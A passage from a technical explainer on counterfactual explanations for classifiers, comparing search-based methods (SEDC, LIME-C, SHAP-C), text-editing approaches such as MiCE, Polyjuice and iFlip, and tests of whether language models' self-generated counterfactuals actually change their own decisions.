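| Flickr | comments on photos | 3 | 28.7% | 28.7% | 28.7% |
| Fraud | fraud | 14 | 100% | 100% | 75.0% |
| TaFeng (shopping) | age | 37 | 93.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Facebook | gender | 85 | 70.3% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| MovieLens 1M | gender | 153 | 89.7% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
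| LibimSeTi (dating site) | gender | 227 | 77.3% | 91.3% | 89.7% |
| Average of all 13 | | | 88.7% | 92.7% | 90.6% |

SEDC explained significantly fewer cases than at least one of the other methods on five of the 13 data sets. Ramon and colleagues trace its failures to flat scores of the either-or kind, which left SEDC guessing at random until it reached the limit of 50 expansions. That limit looks needlessly low, since SEDC typically finished in under a second and was allowed five minutes. They didn't test how many more cases SEDC would have explained with a higher limit, so the benchmark is better evidence against the limit than against best-first search.

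The search methods probably don't explain the Flickr result. Each case has only about three active features, so all three methods can try almost every possible removal, and they all reach the same 28.7 percent. The likely reason is that the nonlinear model predicts the positive class even for many users with an empty record, so no counterfactual exists for those cases. Without Flickr, the averages rise to 93.7, 98.0 and 95.8 percent.

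On the fraud data, SHAP-C gave every feature a weight of zero in the cases it failed to explain, so it could not rank them. According to the preprint, these were the cases with more than 12 active features. A sample of 5,000 can cover all 4,096 subsets of 12 features, but not the 8,192 subsets of 13. With 7,000 samples, the share of cases explained rose to 100 percent. Ramon and colleagues suspect that SHAP needs more samples when one class is very rare, but they didn't separate this from the effect of SHAP's default penalty, which can push weights to exactly zero.

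*The Query Channel* (2026) offers some theory on how many copies such methods need. It treats an explanation as information that has to pass through a limited number of queries to the model. If only *k* of *d* features matter, the number of queries needed to identify them grows roughly as *k* log₂(*d*/*k*), far more slowly than the number needed to estimate a weight for every feature. That favours LIME in its usual form, which keeps only a few features. But LIME-C keeps them all, so this can't be the whole reason LIME-C did better on the fraud data.

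On the size of explanations, the methods hardly differ. The medians for linear models are between one and four features, whichever method is used. A baseline that removed features largely at random needed a median of 30 on the linear LibimSeTi model, where the others needed three. On data sets with two or three active features per case, the random method did as well as the others. The table gives medians for three nonlinear models, with the range of the middle half of cases in brackets:

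| Data set | Method | Features removed | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Movies | SEDC | 1 (1–3) | 0.09 (0.04–0.30) |
| | LIME-C | 2 (1–3) | 0.63 (0.62–0.67) |
| | SHAP-C | 2 (1–3) | 1.11 (1.08–1.16) |
| Facebook | SEDC | 4.5 (1–13.25) | 0.17 (0.02–2.03) |
| | LIME-C | 4 (2–9.2) | 0.39 (0.32–0.55) |
| | SHAP-C | 4.4 (2–10.4) | 0.95 (0.88–1.07) |
| LibimSeTi | SEDC | 2.5 (1–5) | 0.84 (0.19–3.48) |
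| | LIME-C | 3 (2–8.2) | 0.71 (0.58–0.97) |
| | SHAP-C | 3 (2–7.2) | 1.18 (1.09–1.39) |

The sizes include only cases that all three methods explained, so SEDC's failures don't affect them. SEDC had the lowest median time, or tied for it, everywhere except on the nonlinear LibimSeTi model. But its times varied much more, from 0 to 212 seconds in the preprint, while the other two methods never took more than 9 seconds.

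The preprint and the published version of the study report different figures and reach different conclusions. On the nonlinear LibimSeTi model, SHAP-C explained 72.3 percent of cases in the preprint, fewer than SEDC, but 89.7 percent in the published version, far more than SEDC. The preprint gives the time limit as two minutes in one place and five in another, and only the five-minute limit is consistent with a run of 212 seconds. The preprint concludes that LIME-C is the best general alternative. The published article instead concludes that each method has its strengths, which fits the results better.

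The published figures are the ones to use, but some of the article's text is out of date. It still reports no difference in median sizes for linear models, although the table now gives three features for SEDC on Facebook and four for the other methods. It also repeats a mean of about 3.6 features for LIME-C on the nonlinear Facebook model, but the quartiles in the new table imply a mean above 4.

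SEDC is the natural choice for short inputs or linear models. For a nonlinear model and someone with hundreds of actions, it makes sense to try SEDC with a generous limit and fall back on LIME-C. Ramon and colleagues propose a closer combination, in which LIME's ranking determines what a best-first search tries first, but they didn't build it.

### Explaining a filter for adult pages

In their study of adult web pages, Martens and Provost ran SEDC on their linear support vector machine and on a nonlinear one with a radial basis function kernel. The nonlinear model was slightly less accurate, at 93.3 percent. Explanations could have up to 30 words.

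| | Linear model | Nonlinear model |
|---|---|---|
| Pages explained | 84% | 82% |
| Average words in the smallest explanation | 15.1 | 11.1 |
| Average number of smallest explanations | 12 | 18 |
| Average seconds to the first explanation | 3 | 169 |

Fifteen words is long for an explanation, although it is a tiny part of the vocabulary and many of the words need no comment. The search took almost three minutes per page with the nonlinear model because each score took so long to compute, not because it backtracked more. These tests ran in Matlab on a desktop computer more than a decade ago, so the exact times mean little now, but the running time still depends on how quickly the model can score an input.

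Wrongly flagged pages were easier to explain than rightly flagged ones. SEDC explained 90.3 percent of the wrongly flagged pages, using 9.2 words on average, compared with 76.0 percent and 15.3 words for the rightly flagged pages. For one wrongly flagged page, removing "searches" and "airline" was enough to change the classification. This difference is useful because people ask most often about errors. It probably arises because wrongly flagged pages usually contain less evidence, so their scores are closer to the threshold.

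The explanations for 100 flagged pages used 810 different words, some of them Spanish, so a fixed list of the top-weighted words works badly. Ranking words by how often they appear in the explanations gives a better list, headed by "adult", "age", "enter", "site" and "sex". Martens and Provost found that this list explained more pages than any other of the same length, but the comparison is biased in its favour because its words came from explanations of the same 100 pages.

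### Exact answers and newer methods

SEDC's guarantee does not extend to nonlinear models. According to a review by Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, efficient algorithms exist for linear models and single decision trees. The problem is NP-complete for neural networks with the common ReLU units and NP-hard for ensembles of trees, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in the worst case for either. The paper also proves that approximation doesn't help in general. For yes-or-no inputs, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within even an exponential factor of the best value of Wachter and colleagues' objective, unless P = NP.

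These results cover the worst possible models, and finding the closest counterfactual may be much easier for a trained classifier. Artelt and colleagues conclude that, in practice, one should usually aim for a reasonably good counterfactual instead of the closest, as SEDC already does.

Others use exact solvers despite the extra computation. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) translate tree ensembles and ReLU networks into logical or numerical constraints, so that a solver can prove what the model will do. Listing every closest counterfactual takes a lot of computation and is sometimes infeasible, so they look for irreducible sets of features to change and work out which other features have to stay as they are for the new decision to hold.

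The five-film example shows why that second part is useful. Removing films 1 and 2 makes the prediction "not male" regardless of which of the other three films are on the list. Removing films 1 and 3 makes it "not male" only if film 5 stays on the list. Both sets have two films, and SEDC's output doesn't show this difference.

Solvers also use a link between the sets of features that keep a decision and those whose removal changes it. A set that is enough to keep the decision, whatever happens to the other features, must share a member with every set whose removal changes it. Otherwise, the decision could change while every feature in the first set stayed in place. In the example, the smallest sets that keep the decision are {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 3}. From all the irreducible sets of one kind, solvers can derive all those of the other.

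*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) restricts the model to neural additive models, which add up the outputs of separate networks that each take one or a few features as input. For these models, it finds a provably minimum-size set in a number of rounds that grows only linearly. This is the closest equivalent to SEDC's optimality proof for a nonlinear model, but it requires choosing a neural additive model before training.

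*Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* (2023) searches for every irreducible set. When removing a set changes the decision, the method shrinks the set to an irreducible one and rules out every larger set that contains it. When removing a set doesn't change the decision, the method adds to the set for as long as the decision stays the same, then rules out every subset of the result. This last step can lose sets that work when some features count against the decision. For instance, removing films 1, 3 and 5 fails but removing only films 1 and 3 works, so ruling out every subset of {1, 3, 5} would lose {1, 3}. Leaving film 5 out of the search avoids the problem.

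Recent work on behavioural data still uses heuristics much like SEDC. *Explaining Group Recommendations via Counterfactuals* (2026), which deals with items recommended to several people at once, adds items to a set until the recommendation changes, then takes out those it doesn't need. *xai-cola* (2026) is a software library that only does the second step, shortening counterfactuals found by other programs. It cut the number of changes by up to about half on credit and criminal-justice records, but these have few features, so there is much less to search than in a list of Likes. The 2020 benchmark predates these 2026 methods, so it can't show whether any of them beats SEDC or LIME-C on sparse data.

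### When there is no explanation, or an odd one

With a limit of 30 words, SEDC found no explanation for 16 percent of the adult pages under the linear model. Martens and Provost propose giving users *hyper-explanations* of why an explanation is missing or strange. Some of these concern the missed pages discussed earlier. For pages the model did flag, an explanation is usually missing because the page contains too much evidence. One page needed about 40 words removed, each with only a slight effect. Another had so many strong words that its score stayed above the threshold even after more than a dozen of the strongest were removed.

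A missing explanation can have other causes as well, and the person asking should hear which one applies:

| Cause | How to check | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Too much evidence | The score keeps falling but is still above the threshold at the size limit | The best partial set, its effect on the score and the fact that it doesn't change the decision |
| Nothing to find | In a linear model, remove every feature that supports the decision; in others, start by trying an empty input | That the model makes this decision even without the evidence |
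| The search got stuck | Single removals barely move the score | That the search failed, after trying a higher limit or LIME-C |

The check for whether any set of removals would change the classification is conclusive only for linear models. A nonlinear model may assign the same class to the full input and the empty input, but a different class when only some of the words or actions are removed.

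An explanation can make little sense to a reader and still be correct about the model, because removing that set of words or actions does change the model's decision. Sometimes the reader is wrong about what the decision should have been. Three of the pages counted as false alarms had explanations with words such as "porn", "nude" and "prostitution", and the people who labelled those pages harmless seem to have made a mistake.

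In other cases the model is wrong. It would not have flagged one page about investments as adult without the words "welcome", "searches", "jpg", "investments", "index", "fund" and "domain". In such cases, Martens and Provost suggest showing the most similar page in the training data, measuring similarity roughly as the learning algorithm does. Here, that page shared 44 of the investment page's 57 words, including "mutual", "funds" and "trading", and was also labeled adult. A developer could then check whether the label is wrong or whether the training page had adult pictures, which a text model can't process. Confirming that the training page caused the error would require retraining the model without it.

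## Rewriting a text so that its classification changes

SEDC explains a decision by deleting words, which suits a model that only counts them but is cruder for one that processes them in sequence. For example, a classifier might give the invented film review "I was never bored, and the ending is great" a 96 percent probability of being positive. Deleting "great" lowers this to 90 percent, deleting "never" lowers it to 52 percent, and deleting both lowers it to 30 percent. With a threshold of 50 percent, {never, great} is a valid and irreducible explanation.

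The two deletions leave "I was bored, and the ending is". This may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data, which makes the score hard to interpret. *LIME-LLM* (2026) calls such inputs "broken text" in its subtitle. Deleting "great" removes some praise, while deleting "never" turns praise into a complaint, and a list of deleted words doesn't show this difference. Deletion also can't swap two words, or show which replacement for "great", such as "good", "odd" or "dull", would have made the review negative.

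An editor, a program separate from the classifier, fills the gap with new words. The new text should be readable and close to the original, but the classifier should put it in a different class.

### Masking words and filling the gaps

An early editor of this kind is MiCE, which Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, built around T5, a language model that fills gaps in text. Newer methods have largely replaced it, but many of them still follow its steps:

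1. Find the tokens (words or pieces of words) that most influence the classifier, using gradients, which measure how much the score would move if a token's numerical representation changed slightly.
2. Mask between 20 and 55 percent of the tokens in each training text, starting with the most influential. Write the text's class at the top and train T5 to restore what is missing.
3. To explain a decision, write the *other* class at the top, mask the influential tokens and have T5 fill the gaps. Its training leads it to choose words that fit the new class.
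4. Run the results through the classifier, and use a binary search to find the smallest masked share that changes the class. If nothing works, start another round from the three best attempts, up to three rounds in all.

Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on film reviews from IMDb, newsgroup posts on six topics, and RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading questions. It reached the target class for 100 percent of the film reviews, 99.2 percent of the newsgroup posts and 91.5 percent of the RACE texts. On average, it changed 17.3, 26.1 and 33.1 percent of the words respectively, counting insertions, deletions and substitutions. When the class label at the top was missing in either the training or the editing stage, the edits to film reviews grew from 17.3 percent of the words to at least 32.7 percent. Masking random tokens instead of influential ones increased them from 17.3 to 25.7 percent.

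An editor can insert text, so it can reveal that a classifier responds to words missing from the original, which a feature attribution can't highlight. Ross and colleagues planted a flaw in a classifier by adding the phrase "It is interesting to note that" near the correct answer in a tenth of its training texts. The flawed and normal classifiers were both 84 percent accurate on the test set, so accuracy didn't reveal the flaw. But 17.2 percent of MiCE's edits contained part of the planted phrase.

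MiCE needs the classifier's gradients, which an outsider usually can't get, and it is slow. One film review took about 15 seconds, and each round after the first needed 180 rewrites. Ross and colleagues also concede that their edits may not be irreducible. Undoing the changes one by one would catch many such cases, just as putting words back does for SEDC. Later editors also use token importance to decide where to edit. Examples are *TIGTEC* (2023) and RELITC, which Betti, Abrate and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Relevance-based Infilling for Natural Language Counterfactuals*.

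### Rewriting first and consulting the classifier afterwards

Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Polyjuice*, trained the language model GPT-2 on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences so that it could produce variations on any sentence. The user can choose among eight kinds of change, including negation, insertion and a change of quantity, and can put blanks where the change should go. Given "It is great for kids", the model produces variations such as "It is not great for kids" and "It is great for no one".

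Polyjuice generates variations of a text without using the classifier. Someone who wants to explain a decision then runs the variations through the classifier and picks out the interesting ones. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) questions whether this explains the model, since the model is used only as a filter. The rewriting isn't guided towards the decision boundary, so it may never produce the closest counterfactual. *TIGTEC* adds that the approach needs training pairs of original and edited sentences, which don't exist for every classification task.

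One advantage of rewriting without a target is that it also produces edits that should have changed the class but didn't. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a sentiment classifier still labels "It is great for no one" positive. A search that keeps only edits that change the class would discard that sentence.

Wu and colleagues also used Polyjuice to look for behaviour that feature attributions miss. One classifier was 98.2 percent confident that two questions about helping a depressed friend were duplicates. SHAP gave the word "friend" little weight, yet changing it to "woman" in one question flipped the prediction. A person might well agree that the edited questions differ. Thirteen graduate students saw SHAP's weights and tried their own edits, then predicted the classifier's output on such cases. They were wrong 45 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. The researchers had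 picked these cases because they contradicted the SHAP weights, so the result shows that misleading cases exist but not how common they are.

### Asking a language model for a small edit

The usual approach now is to prompt a large language model to rewrite the text, which requires no special training or access to gradients. This replaces purpose-built editors and the older method, described in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), of swapping keywords such as "terrible" and "great" and testing each swap. *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (Tan, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical prompt, which gives the model a review and its current class and tells it to flip the prediction with minimal edits, make no unnecessary changes and return only the new review. In that study the same model also classified the reviews,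 but the prompt works equally well for a separate classifier, provided that someone runs the new review through it.

That last step is necessary because the language model writes a negative review without information about where the classifier's boundary lies. For the running example, it might return "I was never bored, but the ending is weak". This is fluent and changes only two words, but if the classifier still puts the probability of "positive" at 62 percent, the rewrite isn't a counterfactual explanation.

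The classification of a long text is harder to flip. Tan and colleagues had a model name the three most important words in a review, then fill the gaps left by masking them so as to reverse the sentiment. When GPT-4o chose the words without first seeing a counterfactual, the edits flipped its own classification for 93 percent of Amazon reviews (11 words on average), 81 percent of single sentences from film reviews (18 words) and 44 percent of full IMDb reviews (213 words). A long review contains sentences that still support the original class after the edit, such as a closing warning to stay away.

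### Rewriting in rounds

If the first attempt fails, one can report the result to the language model and have it try again. *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) similarly combines prompting with the classifier's output to make training examples for smaller models. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) tests the idea most thoroughly, with a method called iFlip. A language model writes a first edit, and the classifier checks it. If the edit misses the target class, the language model gets the original, its failed attempt and some feedback, and revises until an edit succeeds, for up to five rounds.

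The feedback comes in three kinds, which can also be combined: the classifier's confidence in its current prediction, a list of influential words from an attribution method such as SHAP, or a written criticism of the edit, which the language model composes itself. In the running example, the feedback might be that the classifier is still 62 percent sure the review is positive, that "never" and "bored" matter most, or that the opening still praises the film. The invented scores could then develop as follows:

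| Version | Text | Words changed | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | I was never bored, and the ending is great. | 0 | 96% |
| Deletion | I was bored, and the ending is. | 2 | 30% |
| One-shot rewrite | I was never bored, but the ending is weak. | 2 | 62% |
| Second round | I was often bored, and the ending is weak. | 2 | 12% |
| Second round, with "great" put back | I was often bored, and the ending is great. | 1 | 45% |

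iFlip would stop at the second round. The last row shows why it is worth undoing the changes one at a time afterwards: here, replacing "never" with "often" was enough.

Wang and colleagues tested iFlip on IMDb reviews, AG News articles in four categories, and SNLI sentence pairs. For SNLI, the classifier decides whether the second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. The main classifier was BERT, and three open models, with 7, 32 and 70 billion parameters, did the rewriting. The researchers compared iFlip with three other prompting methods. FIZLE uses a single plain prompt, CGG adds a list of influential words to a single prompt, and Causal What-Ifs has the language model revise its work without outside feedback. The table below gives the results for Llama 3.3, the largest rewriting model. Each cell shows the share of texts whose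 class changed, followed by the similarity in meaning between the original and the edit, where 1 is the maximum.

| Method | Film reviews | News | SNLI, premise edited | SNLI, hypothesis edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE | 92.4%, 0.87 | 41.6%, 0.71 | 40.2%, 0.90 | 53.4%, 0.93 |
| CGG | 88.7%, 0.87 | 52.6%, 0.69 | 30.7%, 0.85 | 27.1%, 0.94 |
| Causal What-Ifs | 92.2%, 0.79 | 63.6%, 0.46 | 37.2%, 0.82 | 42.0%, 0.90 |
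| iFlip, written criticism | 99.6%, 0.90 | 90.0%, 0.53 | 56.6%, 0.82 | 68.0%, 0.86 |
| iFlip, combined feedback | 100%, 0.90 | 97.5%, 0.46 | 59.2%, 0.86 | 60.2%, 0.93 |

Wang and colleagues report an average relative gain of 78.8 percent in flip rate across all settings, with a loss of about 5 percent in similarity.

The extra rounds contribute little on film reviews. Llama needed an average of 0.01 extra rounds per review and OLMo2, the smallest model, needed 0.13, so the first attempt nearly always worked. With OLMo2, FIZLE's single prompt flipped only 58.5 percent of the reviews, so much of iFlip's lead there must come from a better first prompt, which includes a hint about the task.

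Revision helps most with news articles, but the edits are large. One article reports that the mining company Gold Fields has won an appeal in its fight against a hostile $7.1 billion takeover. To change its class from "business" to "world", iFlip turned it into a piece about worldwide discussion of mining and international stability that doesn't mention the takeover. Wang and colleagues present this as an improvement on the previous round, and the classifier did change its answer. But the new text is so different that a reader learns very little from it about what made the original a business story.

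The SNLI results deserve less weight, because the labels may have been mixed up. In all four worked examples, the classifier's label for the original pair looks wrong. In one, it gives "neutral" to "The girl is outside" when the premise has her pushing a scooter over grass. A sample pair printed with its official label is marked "contradiction", although the premise has a woman sweeping in front of a ladder and the hypothesis is "A woman cleans up near a ladder". If the label names were wrong, the language model was given the wrong instructions. Llama's FIZLE rewrites of the premises flipped BERT's label in 40.2 percent of cases, but the same rewrites flipped the label of another classifier, RoBERTa, in 75.9 percent. When iFlip was run against RoBERTa directly, its three tested versions flipped 66.5 to 73.0 percent, so its advantage on premises disappeared.

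Wang and colleagues also tested which parts of iFlip matter, using OLMo2. On news, where there was room to improve, retrying without feedback flipped 74.2 percent of the articles. Listing the words SHAP ranked highest raised this to 80.2 percent, but listing random words did almost as well, at 79.4 percent. Confidence feedback gave 78.4 percent and written criticism 73.5 percent. For this model, most of the benefit came from retrying, and choosing the words with SHAP rather than at random made little difference. That may not hold for larger models, which did clearly better on news with combined feedback than with any single kind. The news experiment also took OLMo2 longer with written criticism (17.9 hours) than with confidence feedback (7.3 hours).

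Stopping at the first success had a much larger effect. When OLMo2 kept revising after a success with confidence feedback, the flip rate fell from 96.4 to 67.7 percent on film reviews and from 78.4 to 50.7 percent on news, because later rounds undid edits that had already worked. A program that saves every valid version would avoid this and could still look for a smaller edit. In the prompts they print for confidence and attribution feedback, Wang and colleagues tell the model that the classifier already predicts the target class and request a smaller edit. This doesn't fit a loop that only sends back failures, so it is worth checking the code before reusing the method.

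### Measuring an edit

Studies of text editors measure whether the edit worked, how much it changed and whether the result reads naturally. The same names can hide different calculations:

| Measure | How to compute it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | The share of texts whose class changes | MiCE counts only flips to the target class; iFlip's reported rate counts any change of class |
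| Edit distance | The fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions of words, usually divided by the length of the original | Removing "not" counts as one change, while a harmless paraphrase may count as ten |
| Semantic similarity | The cosine between numerical representations of the two texts | It has to fall when the target class is a different topic |
| Fluency | How well a language model predicts the text | A dull text can score better than a lively one |

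For fluency, Ross and colleagues mask each token in turn, measure how badly a language model predicts it, and divide the average for the edited text by the average for the original. A result near 1 means that the edit reads about as naturally as the original did. Wang and colleagues use perplexity, computed with GPT-2 on a text of *n* tokens:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

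Lower values mean more predictable text. The ratio suits explanations better because film reviews and forum posts are often unpolished, and a good edit should keep their style.

Improving one of these measures can worsen another. In the running example, deletion flips the class by changing only two words but leaves half a sentence. Repairing the grammar takes more words, and adding a few more complaints would make the flip safer but move the text further from the original. The news results show the same trade-off. With Llama, CGG stayed fairly close to the originals, with a similarity of 0.69, but its perplexity was 122. Causal What-Ifs had a perplexity of 44 and a similarity of 0.46. With iFlip, similarity fell faster after the fourth round, and Wang and colleagues suggest stopping after three or four rounds when closeness to the original matters.

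Any one of these numbers is easy to misread alone. An editor that returned every text unchanged would have perfect similarity but never flip a classification. FIZLE came close to this on news articles with the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3. It had the highest similarity of all the methods, 0.86, and flipped 16.4 percent of the articles. A fair comparison of edit sizes should therefore include only texts that every method flipped.

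### Feeding an editor its own output

Even with a full set of measurements, we can't tell whether an edit was larger than necessary, because there is no universal ground truth to compare it with, as Filandrianos, Dervakos and colleagues (2023) point out in *Counterfactuals of Counterfactuals*. Human edits don't provide one either. Ross and colleagues found that on 76 film reviews, people changed 14.9 percent of the words and MiCE changed a similar 17.9 percent, but MiCE changed only about 30 percent of the words that people did.

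Filandrianos and colleagues propose a test based on back-translation, which means translating a text into another language and back to find errors. The test gives the editor its own output and has it restore the original class. The original text is one known correct answer, so it provides a standard for judging the return edit. If the first edit changed two words, changing them back is enough, so the smallest return edit changes at most two words.

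Suppose an editor has turned the running example into "I was often bored, and the ending is weak". To make the review positive again, it writes "I was never bored for a moment, and the ending is wonderful". That takes five changes when two would have been enough, so the edit is provably too large. If the process is repeated, no edit should be larger than the one before it, because the editor could always undo the previous edit instead. The comparison needs raw counts of changes, since dividing by the length of each starting text can make equal edits look different.

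An editor can pass the test without finding the smallest edit. If it replaces a whole paragraph and then puts the old one back, the two edits are equal in size, but they may both be far too large. Failing the test does show that the editor missed a smaller edit.

### The true label and the model's label

Hamman and colleagues illustrate a counterfactual with "I loved the movie" and "I hated the movie". Any competent sentiment classifier will treat these differently, because the second *is* negative. The edit changes the true label, meaning the class that a careful reader would choose, as well as the model's label. It confirms that the classifier responds to words like "loved", but it does little to distinguish this classifier from any other. There are four possibilities:

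| | The model's label changes | The model's label stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The true label changes** | Any good classifier would do this | The model has missed a change in meaning |
| **The true label stays the same** | The model depends on something that shouldn't decide the matter | Any good classifier would do this |

The two mixed cases reveal most about a particular model. MiCE produced one by changing the rating at the end of a long, enthusiastic film review from "7/10" to "4/10". The classifier then labelled the review negative, although every sentence still praised the film. Ross and colleagues also looked at 902 reviews that MiCE had flipped by changing at most 5 percent of the words. The words it removed unusually often included "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10" when the target was negative, and "4/10" when it was positive. The classifier had apparently learned to rely on the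 score, and the many small edits are better evidence of this than the single review.

"It is great for no one" belongs to the other mixed case, and so does one of iFlip's apparent failures. The language model was supposed to write a sentence that contradicted "The girl is outside". Its first attempt put the girl indoors, which is a contradiction, but the classifier still labelled it "neutral", and three rounds later the label was "entailment". Wang and colleagues count this as an unsuccessful edit, but unless the labels were mixed up, the classifier mislabelled a valid edit.

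A prompt that requests the opposite sentiment will mostly produce edits that reverse the meaning. The results on film reviews fit this. Llama's one-shot FIZLE rewrites changed BERT's classification in 92.4 percent of cases and RoBERTa's in 95.6 percent, without feedback from either classifier. Edits that iFlip had refined against BERT using written criticism also changed RoBERTa's classification in 94.2 percent of cases. An edit that works equally well on two classifiers is poor evidence of how they differ. Nor does it prove that the meaning changed, since two models trained on the same reviews may both have learned to rely on scores in the text.

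Ratings by people can favour the less informative edits. In iFlip's user study, three participants rated edits of ten news articles on a scale from 1 to 6. iFlip with written criticism averaged 5.10 for completeness, compared with 3.27 for FIZLE and 2.83 for CGG, and it also led on satisfaction and feasibility. But participants were instructed to give a completeness rating of only 1 or 2 to a business report in which "this quarter" becomes "this sports quarter" and the model switches to "sports", because the topic is still business. That rating makes sense if the aim is a convincing sports story, but the edit is useful to someone checking the classifier, since a single out-of-place word was enough to change the decision.

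Edits that reverse a text's meaning are useful when the classifier's original prediction was wrong. In one RACE text, a nervous passenger thanks a pilot for "those two trips", meaning his first and his last, and the model wrongly predicted that he had flown twice. When MiCE edited the joke, the prediction changed to "only once", so a developer can see which sentence caused the mistake.

To tell these cases apart, someone has to read the edited text and decide its true label without seeing the model's answer. This is quick. The crowd workers Wu and colleagues hired took a median of ten seconds to label each edited sentence pair.

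## Asking a language model to explain its own decision

If the classifier is itself a language model, the same model can also write the edit. A user can ask for it in the chat where the decision appeared, without a search program or a separate editor. The result is a *self-generated counterfactual*, a changed input that the model offers as one on which it would have decided differently. Producing and checking one takes three steps:

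1. Give the model the input and record its decision.
2. Ask it to change the input so that it would have made a different decision, and name that decision.
3. Give it the changed input in a new conversation that contains nothing from steps 1 and 2, and see what it decides.

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, give an example in which Llama 2 judges from a résumé whether a candidate suits a senior software engineering job. The model answers "no". When asked to edit at most five words so that it would answer "yes", it changes the candidate's bachelor's degree from biology to computer science. In a new session, it answers "yes" to the edited résumé, so changing the degree was enough.

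A model might be good at this because, as Madsen and colleagues point out, the same weights produce the decision and the edit, so the edit could draw on whatever led to the decision. An outside editor such as Polyjuice has no such connection to the classifier. But a model could also pass the check without any information about its own workings. If it classifies and edits film reviews much as people do, its edits will usually flip its own decisions and those of most other classifiers.

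### Why the check needs a fresh context

If the check takes place in the original conversation, the request for a "yes" is still there, and the model may answer "yes" for that reason alone. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, measured how much this matters. They had seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, write counterfactuals for six data sets, and checked each one both with and without the earlier conversation. These are some of the larger differences:

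| Model | Task | Valid in a fresh context | Valid with the earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | school maths problems | 0% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 27B | school maths problems | 6% | 85% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | whether someone earns over $50,000 | 67% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | yes-or-no decisions about people, such as loans | 90% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | sentiment of film reviews | 92% | 54% |

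The earlier conversation usually makes the edits look better, but sometimes it makes them look worse. The figure measured in a fresh context is the relevant one, because the model will read the next applicant's résumé without that conversation.

The maths results are weaker evidence about self-knowledge than the other results. In these tasks, the model has to rewrite a problem so that its own answer becomes a given number. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters had to change the answer to a problem about a care package from 16 to 25. It changed the first weight from two pounds to three, which makes the correct answer 22. When it solved the new problem in a fresh context, it answered 26. The model made one arithmetic mistake in writing the problem and another in solving it, and either would have been enough to fail the check.

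The request also has to name the opposite of the model's own decision, not the opposite of the correct one. If a model wrongly calls a positive review negative and the prompt then asks for a negative version, the model could return the review unchanged and still pass. Madsen and colleagues avoid this by discarding every text the model misclassified, but someone who wants to understand a mistake can't do that.

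They also note that a passed check is more informative than a failed one. A pass shows that the edit changes the decision, but a failure doesn't show that the model can't produce such an edit, because a different prompt or a second attempt might have worked. A user who asked once has still received a false explanation, so Madsen and colleagues treat even one unreliable wording of the prompt as a serious problem.

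### How far the edits overshoot

Running the edit shows whether it works, but not whether a much smaller one would have worked too. To find that out, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* uses three tasks so small that the researchers could put every possible input to the model:

- whether a person earns more than $50,000, given age and education (1,920 inputs);
- whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, given its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600 inputs);
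- whether a patient has heart disease, given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936 inputs).

A template turned each combination of values into a short text description. The researchers stored the model's answer to each description, so they could check an edit by looking up the answer to the edited input. This is equivalent to asking the model in a fresh context, because each stored answer came from a prompt containing only that input. The stored answers also show the nearest input that gets a different decision. The model doesn't have to be right about incomes or heart disease, because the edits are checked only against its own answers.

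To measure distance, the researchers divide the change in each feature by that feature's full range and take the average over all *p* features:

$$d(x, x') = \frac{1}{p} \sum_{k=1}^{p} \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{range}_k}$$

*Excess distance* is how much further the edit goes than necessary, or *d(x, x′)* − *d(x, x\*)*, where *x\** is the nearest input that gets a different decision. Suppose the model places a hypothetical 40-year-old with an associate's degree below $50,000. Ages run from 17 to 96, and there are 24 levels of education. If the smallest change that flips the decision is to a bachelor's degree at the same age, its distance is 0.022. If the model instead proposes a 45-year-old with a master's degree, at a distance of 0.075, the excess distance is 0.053, or about 5 percent of the greatest possible distance.

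The researchers tested Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. In one prompt, they asked only for a change that would reverse the decision. In another, they asked for the smallest such change and explained how to calculate the distance. The table gives averages over the seven models, with excess distance calculated for valid edits only.

| Task | Prompt | Valid | Excess distance | Exact nearest flip |
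|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | any change | 97% | 0.13 | 9% |
| | smallest change | 36% | 0.02 | 18% |
| House prices | any change | 96% | 0.36 | under 0.1% |
| | smallest change | 20% | 0.03 | 12% |
| Heart disease | any change | 98% | 0.36 | under 0.1% |
| | smallest change | 27% | 0.02 | 14% |

When models aren't asked for the smallest change, their edits nearly always work because they are huge. When o3 had to raise a house's price above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house available in 46 percent of cases, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Any sensible model would classify that house as expensive, so the edit reveals almost nothing about where o3's decision changes. When Llama had to raise a person's income above $50,000, it often chose someone aged 30 to 50 with a bachelor's degree, whatever the starting point.

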